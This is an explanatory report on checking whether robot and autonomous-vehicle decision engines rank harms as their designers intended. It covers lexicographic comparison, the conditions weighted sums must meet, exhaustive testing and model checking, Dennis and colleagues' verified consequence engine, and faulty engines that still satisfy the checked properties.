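# Checking that a machine's ranking of harms is the one intended: exhaustive testing and model checking of ethical decision engines

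## How a machine ranks harms, and what it means to check the ranking

Some autonomous machines predict the harm that each available action would cause and take the action whose harm ranks lowest. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with ethical reasoning by computers, have built robots that work this way, and since 2021 German law has required a ranking of harms in driverless cars. Some of these machines rank only four harms by gravity. Even with so few, the order in the program may differ from the one its designers intended, and the difference may go unnoticed for a long time.

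In a simple case, a robot is driving towards a target while a person walks towards a hole in the ground. Normally the robot must not collide with people, but bumping into the person may be the only way to stop them falling in, and a bump is the lesser harm. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes this choice, which comes from an earlier experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, who used small wheeled robots, some of them standing in for people.

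### The decision engine

The decision engine, also called a "consequence engine" in the literature, settles such a choice. It lists the actions open to the robot, simulates each one, and records the harm outcomes, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the person falls into the hole". It then compares the actions by these outcomes and returns the acceptable ones. If there are several, the ordinary controller picks one, for instance the action that brings the robot closest to its target.

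Suppose the robot has three actions and the engine tracks four harms, with the worst on the left:

| Action | Person falls in | Person in a collision | Robot falls in | Robot in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the target | yes | no | no | no |
| Bump into the person early | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bump into the person at the rim | no | yes | yes | yes |

The left-to-right order of the columns is a priority ordering, a ranking of harms from worst to least bad. An engine usually applies it by lexicographic comparison, which works like alphabetical order. It compares two actions on the worst harm first and goes on to lesser harms only to break ties. Each action is written as a row of digits, with 1 for a harm it leads to and 0 for a harm it avoids. Action *a* beats action *b* if, at the first place where their rows differ, *a* has 0 and *b* has 1. The engine returns every action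 that no other action beats. In the table, carrying on is 1000, the early bump is 0101 and the bump at the rim is 0111. Carrying on loses to both bumps at the first digit, and the bump at the rim loses to the early bump at the third, so the engine returns the early bump.

Dennis and colleagues built an engine that reaches this result by filtering. It keeps the actions that are best for people, and from those it keeps the ones that are best for the robot. The method is easy to follow, but it rules out some preferences a designer could reasonably have. For example, a designer might accept that a robot moves too close to a person if this saves the robot from destruction. The engine cannot implement that preference because it considers the robot only when choosing among actions that are equally good for people.

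### How the program's ranking departs from the designers'

The intended ranking is the order the designers meant, and the implemented ranking is the order the program's choices actually follow, even if the code comments or the manual describe a different one. Small mistakes can make the two rankings differ.

The crudest mistake is to reverse the numbering. Suppose the designers number the four harms from 1 to 4, with 1 the gravest, but the programmer's comparison treats larger numbers as graver. The engine then avoids collisions to the robot above all else, so the robot carries on to the target and the person falls. Some notation makes this mistake easy to make. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) sets out a policy for an uncrewed aircraft in which a "greater than" sign between two principles means that breaking the first is *less* serious. The policy therefore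 lists property first and people last, which correctly gives people the highest priority. A programmer who took the sign to mean "matters more" would build an aircraft that protects property ahead of people.

In most situations, nobody would notice that the engine's ranking was reversed. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, expect that everyday decisions usually involve at most one ethical concern, and when the available actions differ on a single harm, every ranking of the harms gives the same answer. The reversed engine and the correct one choose differently only when avoiding one harm means accepting another.

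Errors in weights are harder to notice. Many engines give each harm a score, add up the scores and take the best total, as Winfield's robots did with a weighted sum. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four harms in the table follow the order of the ranking but can still give the wrong result. Carrying on scores 4, and the early bump scores 3 + 1, which is also 4, so the engine treats the fall and the rescue as equally good. If each harm counts at most once per action, a weighted sum matches lexicographic comparison if and only if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller weights. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition.

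When several people are present, a harm can count more than once, which makes the condition harder to meet. For the hole example, Winfield's group suggested a score of 0 for a safe person, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If these are added up over everyone affected, a rescue that involves bumping into two people scores 8, which is less than the 10 for a fall, so the robot goes ahead. A rescue that involves bumping into three people scores 12, so the robot lets the person fall. This is an error if the designers meant any fall to be worse than any number of collisions, but not if they meant that enough collisions outweigh a fall. No trial with one or two people would reveal the error.

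The last error is a missing tie-break in a simple rule that Winfield's group proposed as an alternative to the sum. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule returns the actions that are safe for the robot; otherwise, it returns the actions that are least unsafe for the person. Applied to the table, the second half of the rule returns both bumps, because both leave the person with a collision instead of a fall. This half doesn't take the robot's safety into account, so if the rim is nearer the target, the controller will choose the bump that puts the robot in the hole. The physical robots didn't have this problem because their weighted sum counted danger to the robot, but an engineer who worked from the written rule alone would reproduce the error.

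### Testing, exhaustive checks and model checking

People usually look for such faults by testing. A tester picks some situations, runs the program on them and compares its choices with the expected ones. Tests can find a fault, but passing them shows only that the program chose as expected in the cases the tester thought to try, and the three-person rescue is the sort of case that people leave out.

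A decision engine is easier to check exhaustively than most programs. The robot's surroundings can vary endlessly in position and speed, but the step that compares actions receives only a list of actions, each with a few yes-or-no harm outcomes, and such a list can take only finitely many forms. An outcome combination is one assignment of harm outcomes to all the actions. An exhaustive check examines every outcome combination within stated limits on the number of actions, kinds of harm and individuals. Three actions and four harms already give 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. But each addition multiplies the number, and eventually the check needs too much time or memory to finish, a problem computer scientists call state explosion.

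The check also needs a property, which is a precise statement of what should hold. For the worst harm in the table, the property could be that the engine selects an action that leads to the person's fall only if every other available action leads to it too. A case that breaks the property is a counterexample, and it shows the engineer exactly which inputs produced the wrong choice. The reversed engine breaks this property because it selects the fall when two bumps were available.

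Model checking automates the search. In classic model checking, the engineer writes a model that defines every possible run of the system, and a tool checks the property against all of them. However, the model may differ from the real program. Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, avoids the need for a separate model by running the program itself inside a modified version of the software that normally executes Java. Wherever the program could take more than one path, the tool follows each in turn. To check a decision engine, the engineer attaches it to a verification environment, which stands in for the world and feeds the engine every combination of inputs. A constrained environment leaves out inputs that the engineer assumes are impossible, which saves time but makes the result depend on that assumption.

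A property about ranking concerns the engine's reasons, for example that it selected an action although it predicted a particular harm. Most programs do not record their reasons, but BDI agents make them available. A BDI agent is a program written in terms of beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions, which it stores as data that a person or a tool can inspect. For example, "Action 1 leads to the person's fall" is stored as a belief. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a version of Java PathFinder adapted to such agents, and its properties can refer directly to what the agent believes and has selected. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who did much of the work on checking ethical decision engines, have used AJPF throughout their studies.

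In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, Dennis concedes that model checking handles only finitely many states and so, at one level, "can be seen as a kind of testing". She values it because it automatically explores every path within the scenario. Its finiteness matters mostly for cases outside the scenario. If the model allows only two people, the checker will miss the three-person rescue, just as a careless tester would, but the engineer has had to write that limit down, where a critic can object to it.

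Checking the comparison step does not verify the predictions that go into it. If the simulator fails to predict a fall, even an engine with a perfect ranking will let it happen.

### Verification and validation

Designers start with a ranking in mind and write it down as a specification for the program. Verification checks that the program meets the specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. Dennis and Fisher phrase the two questions as "have we implemented the system correctly?" and "have we implemented the correct system?" If the specification ranks damage to the robot as worse than injury to a person, a program that follows this order in all 4,096 cases will pass verification, but the robot will be dangerous.

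Writers do not always distinguish verification from validation (Nallur's paper describes formal verification as a form of validation), but the two guard against different errors. In their 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher noted that mistakes can enter when engineers put a set of rules into a machine and also when people first express the rules meant to reflect their values. An exhaustive check is good at catching the first kind of mistake. It can also help with the second if the property being checked, such as "if a safe path to the person exists, the robot takes it", describes a scenario in which everyone agrees on the right answer. A counterexample may then expose a specification that nobody would have wanted.

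Dennis and Fisher reject the idea that a system is correct by construction if the people it affects have seen and approved its ordering, partly because of an error in one of their own systems. They argue that people can read and approve a plain-looking statement without working out what it implies when a program applies it literally. I find no good reply to this for anything longer than a simple list, and judging by the weights above, I think even a short list of numbers can be misleading.

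### Where ranked harms come from

The best-known ranking for robots is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from a 1942 short story. Under the First Law a robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Under the Second it "must obey the orders given to it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First. Under the Third it must protect its own existence, as long as this conflicts with neither of the others. Engineers like the laws as test material because the order of precedence is explicit. The laws have well-known defects as ethics, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that Asimov himself argued their shortcomings at length. In the example of the hole, the robot breaks the First Law if it hurts the person by bumping them, and also if it stands by and lets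 them fall. The laws rank harm to people above disobedience and damage to the robot, but they don't rank different harms to people, so an engineer has to supply that ranking.

The "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for autonomous weapons, an early and influential program in machine ethics, does not rank its prohibitions. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the governor intercepts any proposed action that involves lethal force, gathers evidence about the situation and tests the action against a set of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes the action if it breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. If the action passes, the governor searches for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. This last stage compares only ways of carrying out a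 permitted attack. When every plan breaks a prohibition, the governor forbids them all, whereas an engine with a priority ordering returns the least bad plan. A check of the governor must therefore show that it never lets a forbidden action through, while a check of the ranking engine must show that it lets a harmful action through only when all the others are at least as bad.

Germany has put part of a ranking into law. Its 2021 act on autonomous driving covers driverless vehicles in approved areas and requires them to have an accident-avoidance system. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets three requirements for this system in § 1e(2) no. 2. The system must aim to avoid and reduce damage. If it cannot avoid harming one or another of several legally protected interests,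 it must take their importance into account, with the protection of human life as the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics. The parliamentary committee's report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), left these requirements unchanged. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, restated the rule as current law in *Autonomes Fahren* (May 2026).

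This fixes the top of a priority ordering but leaves most of the rest open. The paragraph does not rank animals against property or settle whether two lives count for more than one. A manufacturer has to fill those gaps before it has a complete ranking to program. The ban on personal characteristics, however, translates easily into a checkable property, which is that swapping the ages of two people in danger, with nothing else changed, must not alter the choice between the two manoeuvres.

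Under the Bundesregierung's text, the manufacturer must also make a binding declaration, to the federal motor transport authority and in the operating manual, that the vehicle meets these requirements. The declaration therefore includes a claim about how the program ranks harms. Every decision engine, including the one in the robot beside the hole, raises the question of what evidence would justify the claim that its ranking is the intended one.

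## What an exhaustive check must cover, and what it proves

Before running an exhaustive check, an engineer needs to know how many outcome combinations it must cover. Counts, examples and derivations below without a named source are worked out here from the definitions.

### Counting the cases

Each of *k* kinds of harm either happens or does not, so an action can have 2^*k* rows of harm outcomes. Any row for one action can occur alongside any rows for the others, so *m* actions give (2^*k*)^*m* = 2^(*km*) outcome combinations.

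| Kinds of harm | Actions | Outcome combinations | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 64 | under a millisecond |
| 4 | 4 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 8 | 4 | 4,294,967,296 | 72 minutes |

A million runs a second is a fair guess for a small comparison function that a test program calls directly. A model checker that also stores the program's state takes longer per case. Adding a fifth action to the last row multiplies the number of cases by 256, which increases the running time from 72 minutes to about 13 days.

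If a harm is recorded only as yes or no, one injured person counts the same as three. If each harm can affect up to *n* individuals, each entry in a row takes one of *n* + 1 values, and the count rises to (*n* + 1)^(*km*). Three harms and two actions give 729 combinations for *n* = 2. Four harms and four actions with up to three individuals give 4^16, the same number as eight yes-or-no harms with four actions.

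If the order in which the actions arrive makes no difference to the engine, the engineer can check about 183 million combinations instead of all 4.3 billion. But an engine that wrongly favours whichever action comes first may pass a check of only the 183 million, so the engineer has to be sure that order makes no difference before relying on the shorter check.

### An engine that ranks every single harm correctly

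Suppose the designers of a delivery robot intend a lexicographic comparison of harms, with injury to a person ranked above injury to an animal, and injury to an animal above damage to property. The programmer gives the three harms weights of 6, 4 and 3, and the program returns the action with the smallest total weight. A tester who compares single harms against each other finds nothing wrong, since 6 is more than 4 and 4 is more than 3.

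An action can cause any of eight sets of harms. The table lists them in the designers' intended order, from least bad to worst. The digits stand for harm to a person, an animal and property.

| Harms caused | Digits | Engine's total |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0 |
| property | 001 | 3 |
| animal | 010 | 4 |
| animal and property | 011 | 7 |
| person | 100 | 6 |
| person and property | 101 | 9 |
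| person and animal | 110 | 10 |
| all three | 111 | 13 |

The totals should rise all the way down, but they fall from 7 to 6 in the middle. If one action would injure an animal and damage property while the other would injure a person, the engine chooses the action that injures the person.

With two actions there are 64 combinations. In 8 of them both actions have the same row, and the other 56 contain each of the 28 possible pairs of rows twice, once in each order. The engine gets one pair wrong, so 2 of the 64 cases are wrong. Ten cases drawn at random would miss the fault about 73% of the time. With four actions, 194 of 4,096 cases are wrong, or 4.7%. With ten actions the share drops to 0.7%, because a list of ten usually contains an action less harmful than either row in that pair.

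Tests of single harms leave more possible rankings open as the list of harms grows. In *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan counts the rankings of sets in which adding the same item to both sides never changes a comparison. Once the order of the single items is fixed, three items allow two such rankings. For the delivery robot, these are the designers' ranking and the one that the 6-4-3 engine follows. Four items allow 14 rankings. Sets of weights can produce 516 rankings for five items and more than 214 million for seven.

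### The condition on the weights

The previous section's condition, that each weight must exceed the sum of all the smaller ones, follows from a worst case. Number the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ from the gravest harm down. Take two actions *a* and *b* that agree on every harm before harm *i*, which *b* causes and *a* avoids. Lexicographic comparison prefers *a*. In the sum, *b* pays *w*ᵢ, and the case least favourable to *a* is the one in which *a* causes every lesser harm and *b* causes none of them. So *a* has the smaller total in every case exactly when

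*w*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *w*ₖ.

In the 6-4-3 engine, the weight for a person would have to exceed 4 + 3 = 7. Raising it from 6 to 8 fixes the engine, and the smallest whole numbers that work are 4, 2 and 1. A weight of exactly 7 is not enough, because the two actions would tie and the controller might pick the one that injures the person. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026), which ranks working time above vehicle costs, guards against such ties by adding 1 to the weight it calculates.

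When up to *n* individuals can suffer each harm, action *b* may injure only one person more than *a*, while *a* causes every lesser harm *n* times and *b* causes none. The condition becomes

*w*ᵢ > *n* × (*w*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

and the smallest whole-number weights, from the bottom up, are 1, *n* + 1, (*n* + 1)² and so on. The repaired engine with weights 8, 4 and 3 passes all 64 yes-or-no cases. If up to two individuals can suffer each harm, it gets 44 of the 729 cases wrong. For instance, injuring two animals now costs as much as injuring one person. Weights of 9, 3 and 1 fix this for two individuals but produce the same tie with three animals.

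The same condition appears in work on software installation, where a program must choose packages under ranked preferences. Argelich, Lynce and Marques-Silva (2009), in *On Solving Boolean Multilevel Optimization Problems*, allow a different number of items at each level, so each weight must exceed the combined weight of all items at lower levels. In their example, a package the user requested weighs 8, a package already installed weighs 4, and each of three remaining packages weighs 1. The two higher weights exceed the totals below them by only 1 (4 against 3, and 8 against 7), so a fourth remaining package would break the ranking. *Solving Linux Upgradeability Problems Using Boolean Optimization* (2010) has a top weight of the form (*n* + 1)², as the formula above requires for three levels.

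Both papers also describe a method without weights, which optimises the top level first, holds that result fixed and then moves to the next level. Argelich and colleagues did so because the large weights left some solvers unable to handle some of their problems. An engine can likewise compare the number of injured people first, the number of injured animals only if those are equal, and property last. This comparison is correct for any number of individuals, so it seems the better repair for a strict ranking.

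Engineers sometimes choose weights without deriving them from a condition. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) uses powers of 2 and reports that they gave the lexicographic solution on the instances it tested. Powers of 2 always work for yes-or-no harms, but when objectives can take larger values, success on some instances does not guarantee success on others. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that for linear programmes, which are optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints, a weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic solution if the base of the powers is large enough. In the earlier results it discusses, however, the weights depend on the numbers in the particular problem.

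The repair fails for harms on a continuous scale, such as the force of an impact. Whatever the weights, two actions may differ so little on the gravest harm that a difference in a lesser harm outweighs it. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) handles graded violations of driving rules with weights that grow apart as a parameter increases. For any two decisions, the priority order holds once the parameter is large enough, but the size needed varies from pair to pair. Changing the formula does not help, because the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent a lexicographic preference over two goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*.

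A correct proof about weights may not cover the program that runs. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) rank a vehicle's possible paths by which rules each path satisfies. They prove that if the weights grow by a factor above 2 from each rule to the next more important one, satisfying a rule always outweighs satisfying all the less important ones together. The proof uses a formula that gives full credit for a satisfied rule and none for a broken one. But the optimiser needs a smooth function, so the program replaces this jump with a steep curve.

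Near the boundary between satisfying and breaking a rule, the smooth version can reverse the ranking. This happens, for example, with two rules and the settings that Veer and colleagues plot, a growth factor of 2.01 and a steepness of 30. One path satisfies the important rule by a margin of 0.001 and breaks the lesser rule by 1. The other breaks the important rule by 0.001 and satisfies the lesser one by 1. The exact formula scores the first path higher, by 3.5 to 2.5, but the smooth one scores the second higher, by 4.5 to 1.6 (scores calculated for this report). A steeper curve narrows the range of margins where this happens but does not eliminate it.

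### When fewer cases are enough

A much smaller check may be enough if an engineer already knows something about how the engine works, for example that it follows one consistent ranking. If such an engine prefers 000 to 001 and 001 to 010, it must also prefer 000 to 010, and the same reasoning extends down the table above. The eight sets of harms form 28 pairs, but checking the 7 pairs that are neighbours in the table is enough to establish the whole order. The 6-4-3 engine fails on the fourth of these, which compares harm to an animal and property with harm to a person.

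The saving grows quickly with the number of harms. Eight harms give 256 sets and 32,640 pairs, of which only 255 are neighbours in the ranking. If the engine's choices from longer lists also follow from its pairwise choices, 255 comparisons replace the 4.3 billion runs needed to test four actions exhaustively.

Either assumption can fail. Consistency fails, for example, if an engine looks up each pair of rows in a table of 28 entries and someone has mistyped the entry for a person against property. The engine still passes all 7 comparisons between neighbouring rows, because none of them uses that entry, but it will injure a person to protect property.

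Ignoring small differences can also make a ranking inconsistent. Suppose an engine scores actions for injury and damage, and compares damage only when the injury scores differ by one point or less. Action A has injury 1 and damage 3, action B has 2 and 2, and action C has 3 and 1. B beats A on damage and C beats B on damage, but A beats C on injury. Each action therefore loses to another, so an engine that returns only unbeaten actions returns nothing. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this rule in 1969 as a model of human choice. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) notes that he found such cycles in people's choices between gambles, though later experiments did not find conclusive support.

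A program that adds up scores can still produce strict cycles if it first ignores small differences in each criterion. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) cites a result by Yew-Kwang Ng that this can happen with as few as two criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example in which comparing neighbouring options is a poor guide to comparing distant ones. Each of 1,000 cups of coffee contains one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and the last are plainly different.

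The assumption about longer lists can fail even if every pairwise choice is correct. Suppose an engine removes the worst action and returns the rest, or returns all the actions if they are equally bad. With two actions, it gives the right answer in all 64 cases. With three, it returns both the best and the second best whenever all three rows differ, so it is wrong in 336 of 512 cases.

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) gives an example with the same pattern and restates Amartya Sen's theorem on when pairwise choices determine all the others. Two conditions must hold. An option chosen from a list must still be chosen when other options are removed, and an option chosen from each of two lists must be chosen from the combined list. The engine that removes only the worst action breaks the first condition. When it can damage property, injure an animal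 or injure a person, it accepts injuring the animal, but it rejects injuring the animal once injuring a person is no longer an option.

Reading the code is sometimes enough to check both assumptions. They hold if the engine calculates one number for each action, based only on that action's harms, and returns the actions with the smallest number. For code that is harder to follow, an engineer may need a logical proof, perhaps with an automated solver.

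If the engineer also knows that adding the same harm to both actions never changes a comparison, Maclagan proves that the neighbouring pairs with no harm in common determine the whole ranking. Only 3 of the 7 pairs qualify: nothing against property, property against animal, and animal and property together against person. In general there is one such pair for each harm, comparing it with all the lesser harms together, as the condition on the weights does. An engine with eight yes-or-no harms that is known to add fixed weights therefore needs only eight comparisons.

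This shortcut fails if the harms interact. Suppose a programmer uses the correct weights 4, 2 and 1 but adds a surcharge of 2 when an action both injures a person and damages property. All 3 comparisons still give the right result. But injuring a person and damaging property now scores 7, while injuring a person and an animal scores 6, so the engine injures the animal to spare the property.

Weights also cannot express every ranking that obeys Maclagan's rule. With five items in a fixed order, there are 546 such rankings, and weights can produce only 516 of them. Maclagan gives an example of one they cannot produce. When four of its comparisons between sets are added together, the same items appear on both sides, so the total weights would have to be equal, but the ranking requires them to differ. Designers who wanted such a ranking could not program it as a sum of weights, though they could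 always do so for a lexicographic ranking of yes-or-no harms.

### Judging each run

Running the engine on every combination is useful only if there is a way to tell whether each answer is right. One method is to write a simpler reference program that works out the intended choice for each combination, then report any difference between its answers and the engine's. For a lexicographic ranking, the reference program can be very short, because it only has to read each row of digits as a binary number and return the actions with the smallest number.

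Another method checks separate properties, one for each harm. Dennis and colleagues did this for an engine with four actions and four harms. One of their properties requires that the engine select an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action would also do so, or would put a human in the hole or in a collision. In general, the engine may select an action that causes a harm only if every alternative causes that harm or a worse one. They concluded that the engine captured their intended order of priorities.

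Properties of this form can miss a wrong choice when both actions cause the same grave harm. For example, suppose each action injures a person, but one also injures an animal and the other also damages property. The engine should choose the action that damages property. If it chooses the one that injures the animal, the formal property about animals still holds, because the alternative causes a graver harm, the injury to the person, even though both actions cause it. With three harms, the properties miss wrong choices of this kind in 7 of the 28 pairs, and with four harms in 35 of 120 (counts worked out here). An engine could therefore ignore lesser harms whenever every available action injured a person and still satisfy every property. Dennis and colleagues' engine shows no sign of this fault, since its filter compares lesser harms after a tie, but these properties alone would not reveal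 it.

The corrected property is that if the selected action causes a harm that an alternative avoids, the alternative must cause some graver harm that the selected action avoids. The engineer must also require the engine to return at least one action, because an engine that selects nothing satisfies every property that begins "if the engine selects". The third requirement is that the engine leaves out an action only if another action beats it. Checking all three requirements is equivalent to comparing the engine with the reference ranking.

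The reference program needs a complete ranking and can repeat the programmer's mistake, although it looks more thorough than checking properties. If the programmer who chose 6, 4 and 3 also writes the reference program with those weights, the engine and the reference program will agree in all 64 cases. A property taken directly from the designers, such as never injuring a person when an alternative injures nobody, would expose the error. Properties can also cover a partial ranking, such as the German rule that puts human life first and leaves much of the rest open. With so few cases, there is little reason to choose only one method.

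### What a pass proves

If an engine matches the reference ranking in every case for *k* harms, *m* actions and up to *n* individuals, this proves that it returns exactly the actions the ranking accepts for any list of *m* actions within those limits. The proof has no sampling error, but it assumes that the verification environment supplied every combination, that the robot runs the program that was checked, and that the engine's answer depends only on the list it receives.

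The last assumption is easy to overlook. To stop a robot from switching back and forth between actions, a programmer might have the engine store its previous choice and stay with it when the new totals are close. Such an engine could pass all 64 cases from a fresh start and fail some of them later, so the check would have to combine every list with every possible state of the engine's memory.

A pass proves nothing about cases outside the bounds without a further argument. For example, the engine that removes only the worst action is always right with two actions but wrong in about two thirds of cases with three. An engineer can make the program refuse any list of actions longer than those checked, but someone must then decide what the robot does after a refusal.

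The proof also covers only harms that appear in the rows. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues that formal verification requires as much care as testing in choosing how much detail of the system and its surroundings to represent. He calls the difference between the designers' model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". In the delivery robot's rows, a bruise and a fatal injury are both a 1 under "person", so even a flawless engine will kill an animal to spare someone a bruise.

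Whether the designers accept this is a question of validation, which is also easier with a small engine. The designers can read all 28 pairs in a few minutes and object to any choice they did not intend. With eight harms, there are 32,640 pairs, more than anyone will read.

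## Model checking a decision engine on its own

In the autumn of 2014, Louise Dennis wrote a small decision engine in Java, based on the one Alan Winfield's group had put on wheeled robots. She used a model checker to run it on every combination of four harms for four actions. Dennis and colleagues presented the result at a workshop on AI and ethics the following January. Her public notebook, the Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), records how the engine changed from day to day.

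### Two filters

The engineer gives the engine a precedence order over types of actor, which here puts humans before robots, and a severity score for each outcome. In Winfield's design, a safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. Two people in the same scene both count as "human", so the order does not rank one above the other.

Two functions then choose the actions. One of them deals with a single type of actor. It adds up each action's scores for that type and keeps the actions with the lowest total:

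total(*a*, *t*) = the sum of the scores of all outcomes of action *a* for actors of type *t*.

The other function works down the precedence order and applies this filter to the remaining actions at each step. The engine therefore keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans and, from those, the ones with the lowest total for robots.

Winfield (2014) gives an example in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that is small enough to run by hand. A robot faces a hole, and a person is walking towards the same hole. If the robot turns left or stands still, it stays safe, and if it goes straight ahead, it falls in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person and stops them from falling.

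| Move | Person | Score | Robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | falls in | 10 | safe | 0 |
| Go straight ahead | falls in | 10 | falls in | 10 |
| Turn right | collision | 4 | collision | 4 |
| Stand still | falls in | 10 | safe | 0 |

The lowest human total is 4, so only the right turn passes the first filter. The second filter has nothing left to remove, so the robot turns right and bumps into the person.

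If the person is already too close to the rim for the robot to reach them, they fall whatever the robot does, and a right turn hits nobody. All four human totals are 10, so the first filter removes nothing. The robot's totals are 10 for going straight ahead and 0 for the other three moves, so the second filter removes going straight ahead, which would destroy the robot in the hole without saving the person.

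### Running every combination

Dennis first ran the engine in a simulated 5×5 grid with a robot, two people and a hole, which tested it only on the choices that arose there. On 2 October she wrote in the Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook that it would be "really nice" to verify the engine independently of its surroundings, and four days later she had done so for one property.

Dennis first had to extend the engine, because the model checker, AJPF, evaluates properties about what an agent believes, and the engine had no beliefs. She made it store the predicted outcomes of every action, and its final selection, as beliefs that AJPF could read.

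She then replaced the robot's simulator with a verification environment. It gives the engine four actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which don't stand for any particular movements. For each action, the environment randomly sets whether the person falls in, whether the person is in a collision, whether the robot falls in and whether the robot is in a collision. An ordinary run of the program would generate one test case this way. AJPF follows both branches of every random choice, so it covers all 16 possible combinations of outcomes for each action, and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions together.

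Some of these combinations could never arise in the grid, where a bump always counts as a collision for both the robot and the person. The verification environment also produces collisions for only one of them. A constrained environment that tied the two together would have needed only 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, but the result would have depended on the assumption that every collision involves both. It would not have covered a person who stumbles into a wall while avoiding the robot.

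According to the notebook, AJPF took almost two hours to check one property, or about a tenth of a second per combination. This is far slower than calling the function directly because AJPF also stores the states it reaches so it can return to each fork. If the time grows in proportion to the number of combinations, adding a fifth action or a fifth harm would have made the check take more than a day.

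### Properties (7) and (8)

Dennis and colleagues print two of the properties they proved, numbered (7) and (8). Under property (7), if the engine selects *a*₁ although it predicts that *a*₁ leads to the person's fall, it must also predict the person's fall for *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄. Under property (8), described in the previous section, if the selected *a*₁ puts the robot in the hole, each of the other actions must lead to the robot's fall, the person's fall or a collision for the person. They proved similar properties for the two kinds of collision and concluded that the engine captured the order of priorities they had intended.

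If a programmer reversed the precedence order, the engine would let the person fall to save the robot from a collision, and AJPF would report a counterexample to property (7). Checking property (8) would also reveal the missing tie-break in Winfield's written rule, which considers the robot's safety only if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. Suppose *a*₁ puts the robot in the hole, *a*₂ harms nobody, and the other two actions let the person fall. Because the person's safety differs between the actions, the rule ignores the robot's safety and returns both *a*₁ and *a*₂, and selecting *a*₁ violates (8).

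Dennis had fixed a similar bug a week before the check. On 30 September she noted that the engine should find the best action for every actor, even if some actors have priority, and she changed it to keep filtering down the list. An engine that ignored the robot would fail (8) even in a simple case with one action that puts the robot in the hole and three harmless actions.

### Wrong engines that pass

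Other faults go undetected because, as the previous section explained, properties of this form can miss a wrong choice between actions that share a grave harm. For example, an altered engine might work like the original but return all four actions whenever all four lead to the person's fall. In the scene with the person at the rim, it would accept driving straight into the hole. If the robot's target lay on the far side, the controller might well choose that move because it ends nearest the target.

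The altered engine ignores the lesser harms when every alternative leads to the person's fall, and otherwise behaves like the original. This change is enough to satisfy (7), (8) and the properties for the two kinds of collision.

Each action's other three harms can occur in eight combinations, so all four actions lead to the person's fall in 8⁴ = 4,096 of the 65,536 cases. The altered engine returns every action in these cases, which is correct only in the eight where the four rows are identical. It is therefore wrong in 4,088 cases, or about 6% of the total.

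That engine is hypothetical, but an earlier version of Dennis's own engine has a similar weakness. Until 1 October, the engine scored each type of actor by the worst outcome that an action had for that type, so a person who falls scores 10 whether or not they are also in a collision. Suppose all four available actions make the person fall. The first also causes a collision for the person, the second causes one for the robot, and the other two cause both. The intended ranking accepts only the second action, but the earlier scoring rates the first two as equal for the person and selects the first because it avoids a collision for the robot. The earlier version also satisfies all four properties, so the check that Dennis ran on 6 October would not have distinguished it from its replacement.

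The reason is that the four properties together require only that the gravest harm of a selected action be no graver than that of any alternative. For example, if the robot's fall is the gravest harm that *a*₁ causes, (8) requires every alternative to cause that harm or a graver one. If *a*₁ also leads to a collision for the robot, the property for that harm adds nothing, because every alternative already causes something graver. An engine could therefore satisfy all four properties by comparing only the gravest harms.

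The table gives the number of cases in which each faulty engine returns a different list from the intended ranking. The counts come from the definitions above. In the last row, "safe actions" in Winfield's rule is taken to mean the actions least harmful to the robot.

| Faulty engine | Satisfies the four properties | Wrong cases out of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns every action if all lead to the person's fall | yes | 4,088 |
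| Scores each type of actor by its worst outcome | yes | 5,382 |
| Compares only the gravest harm of each action | yes | 12,898 |
| Ignores the robot unless the person is equally safe in every case | no | 21,888 |

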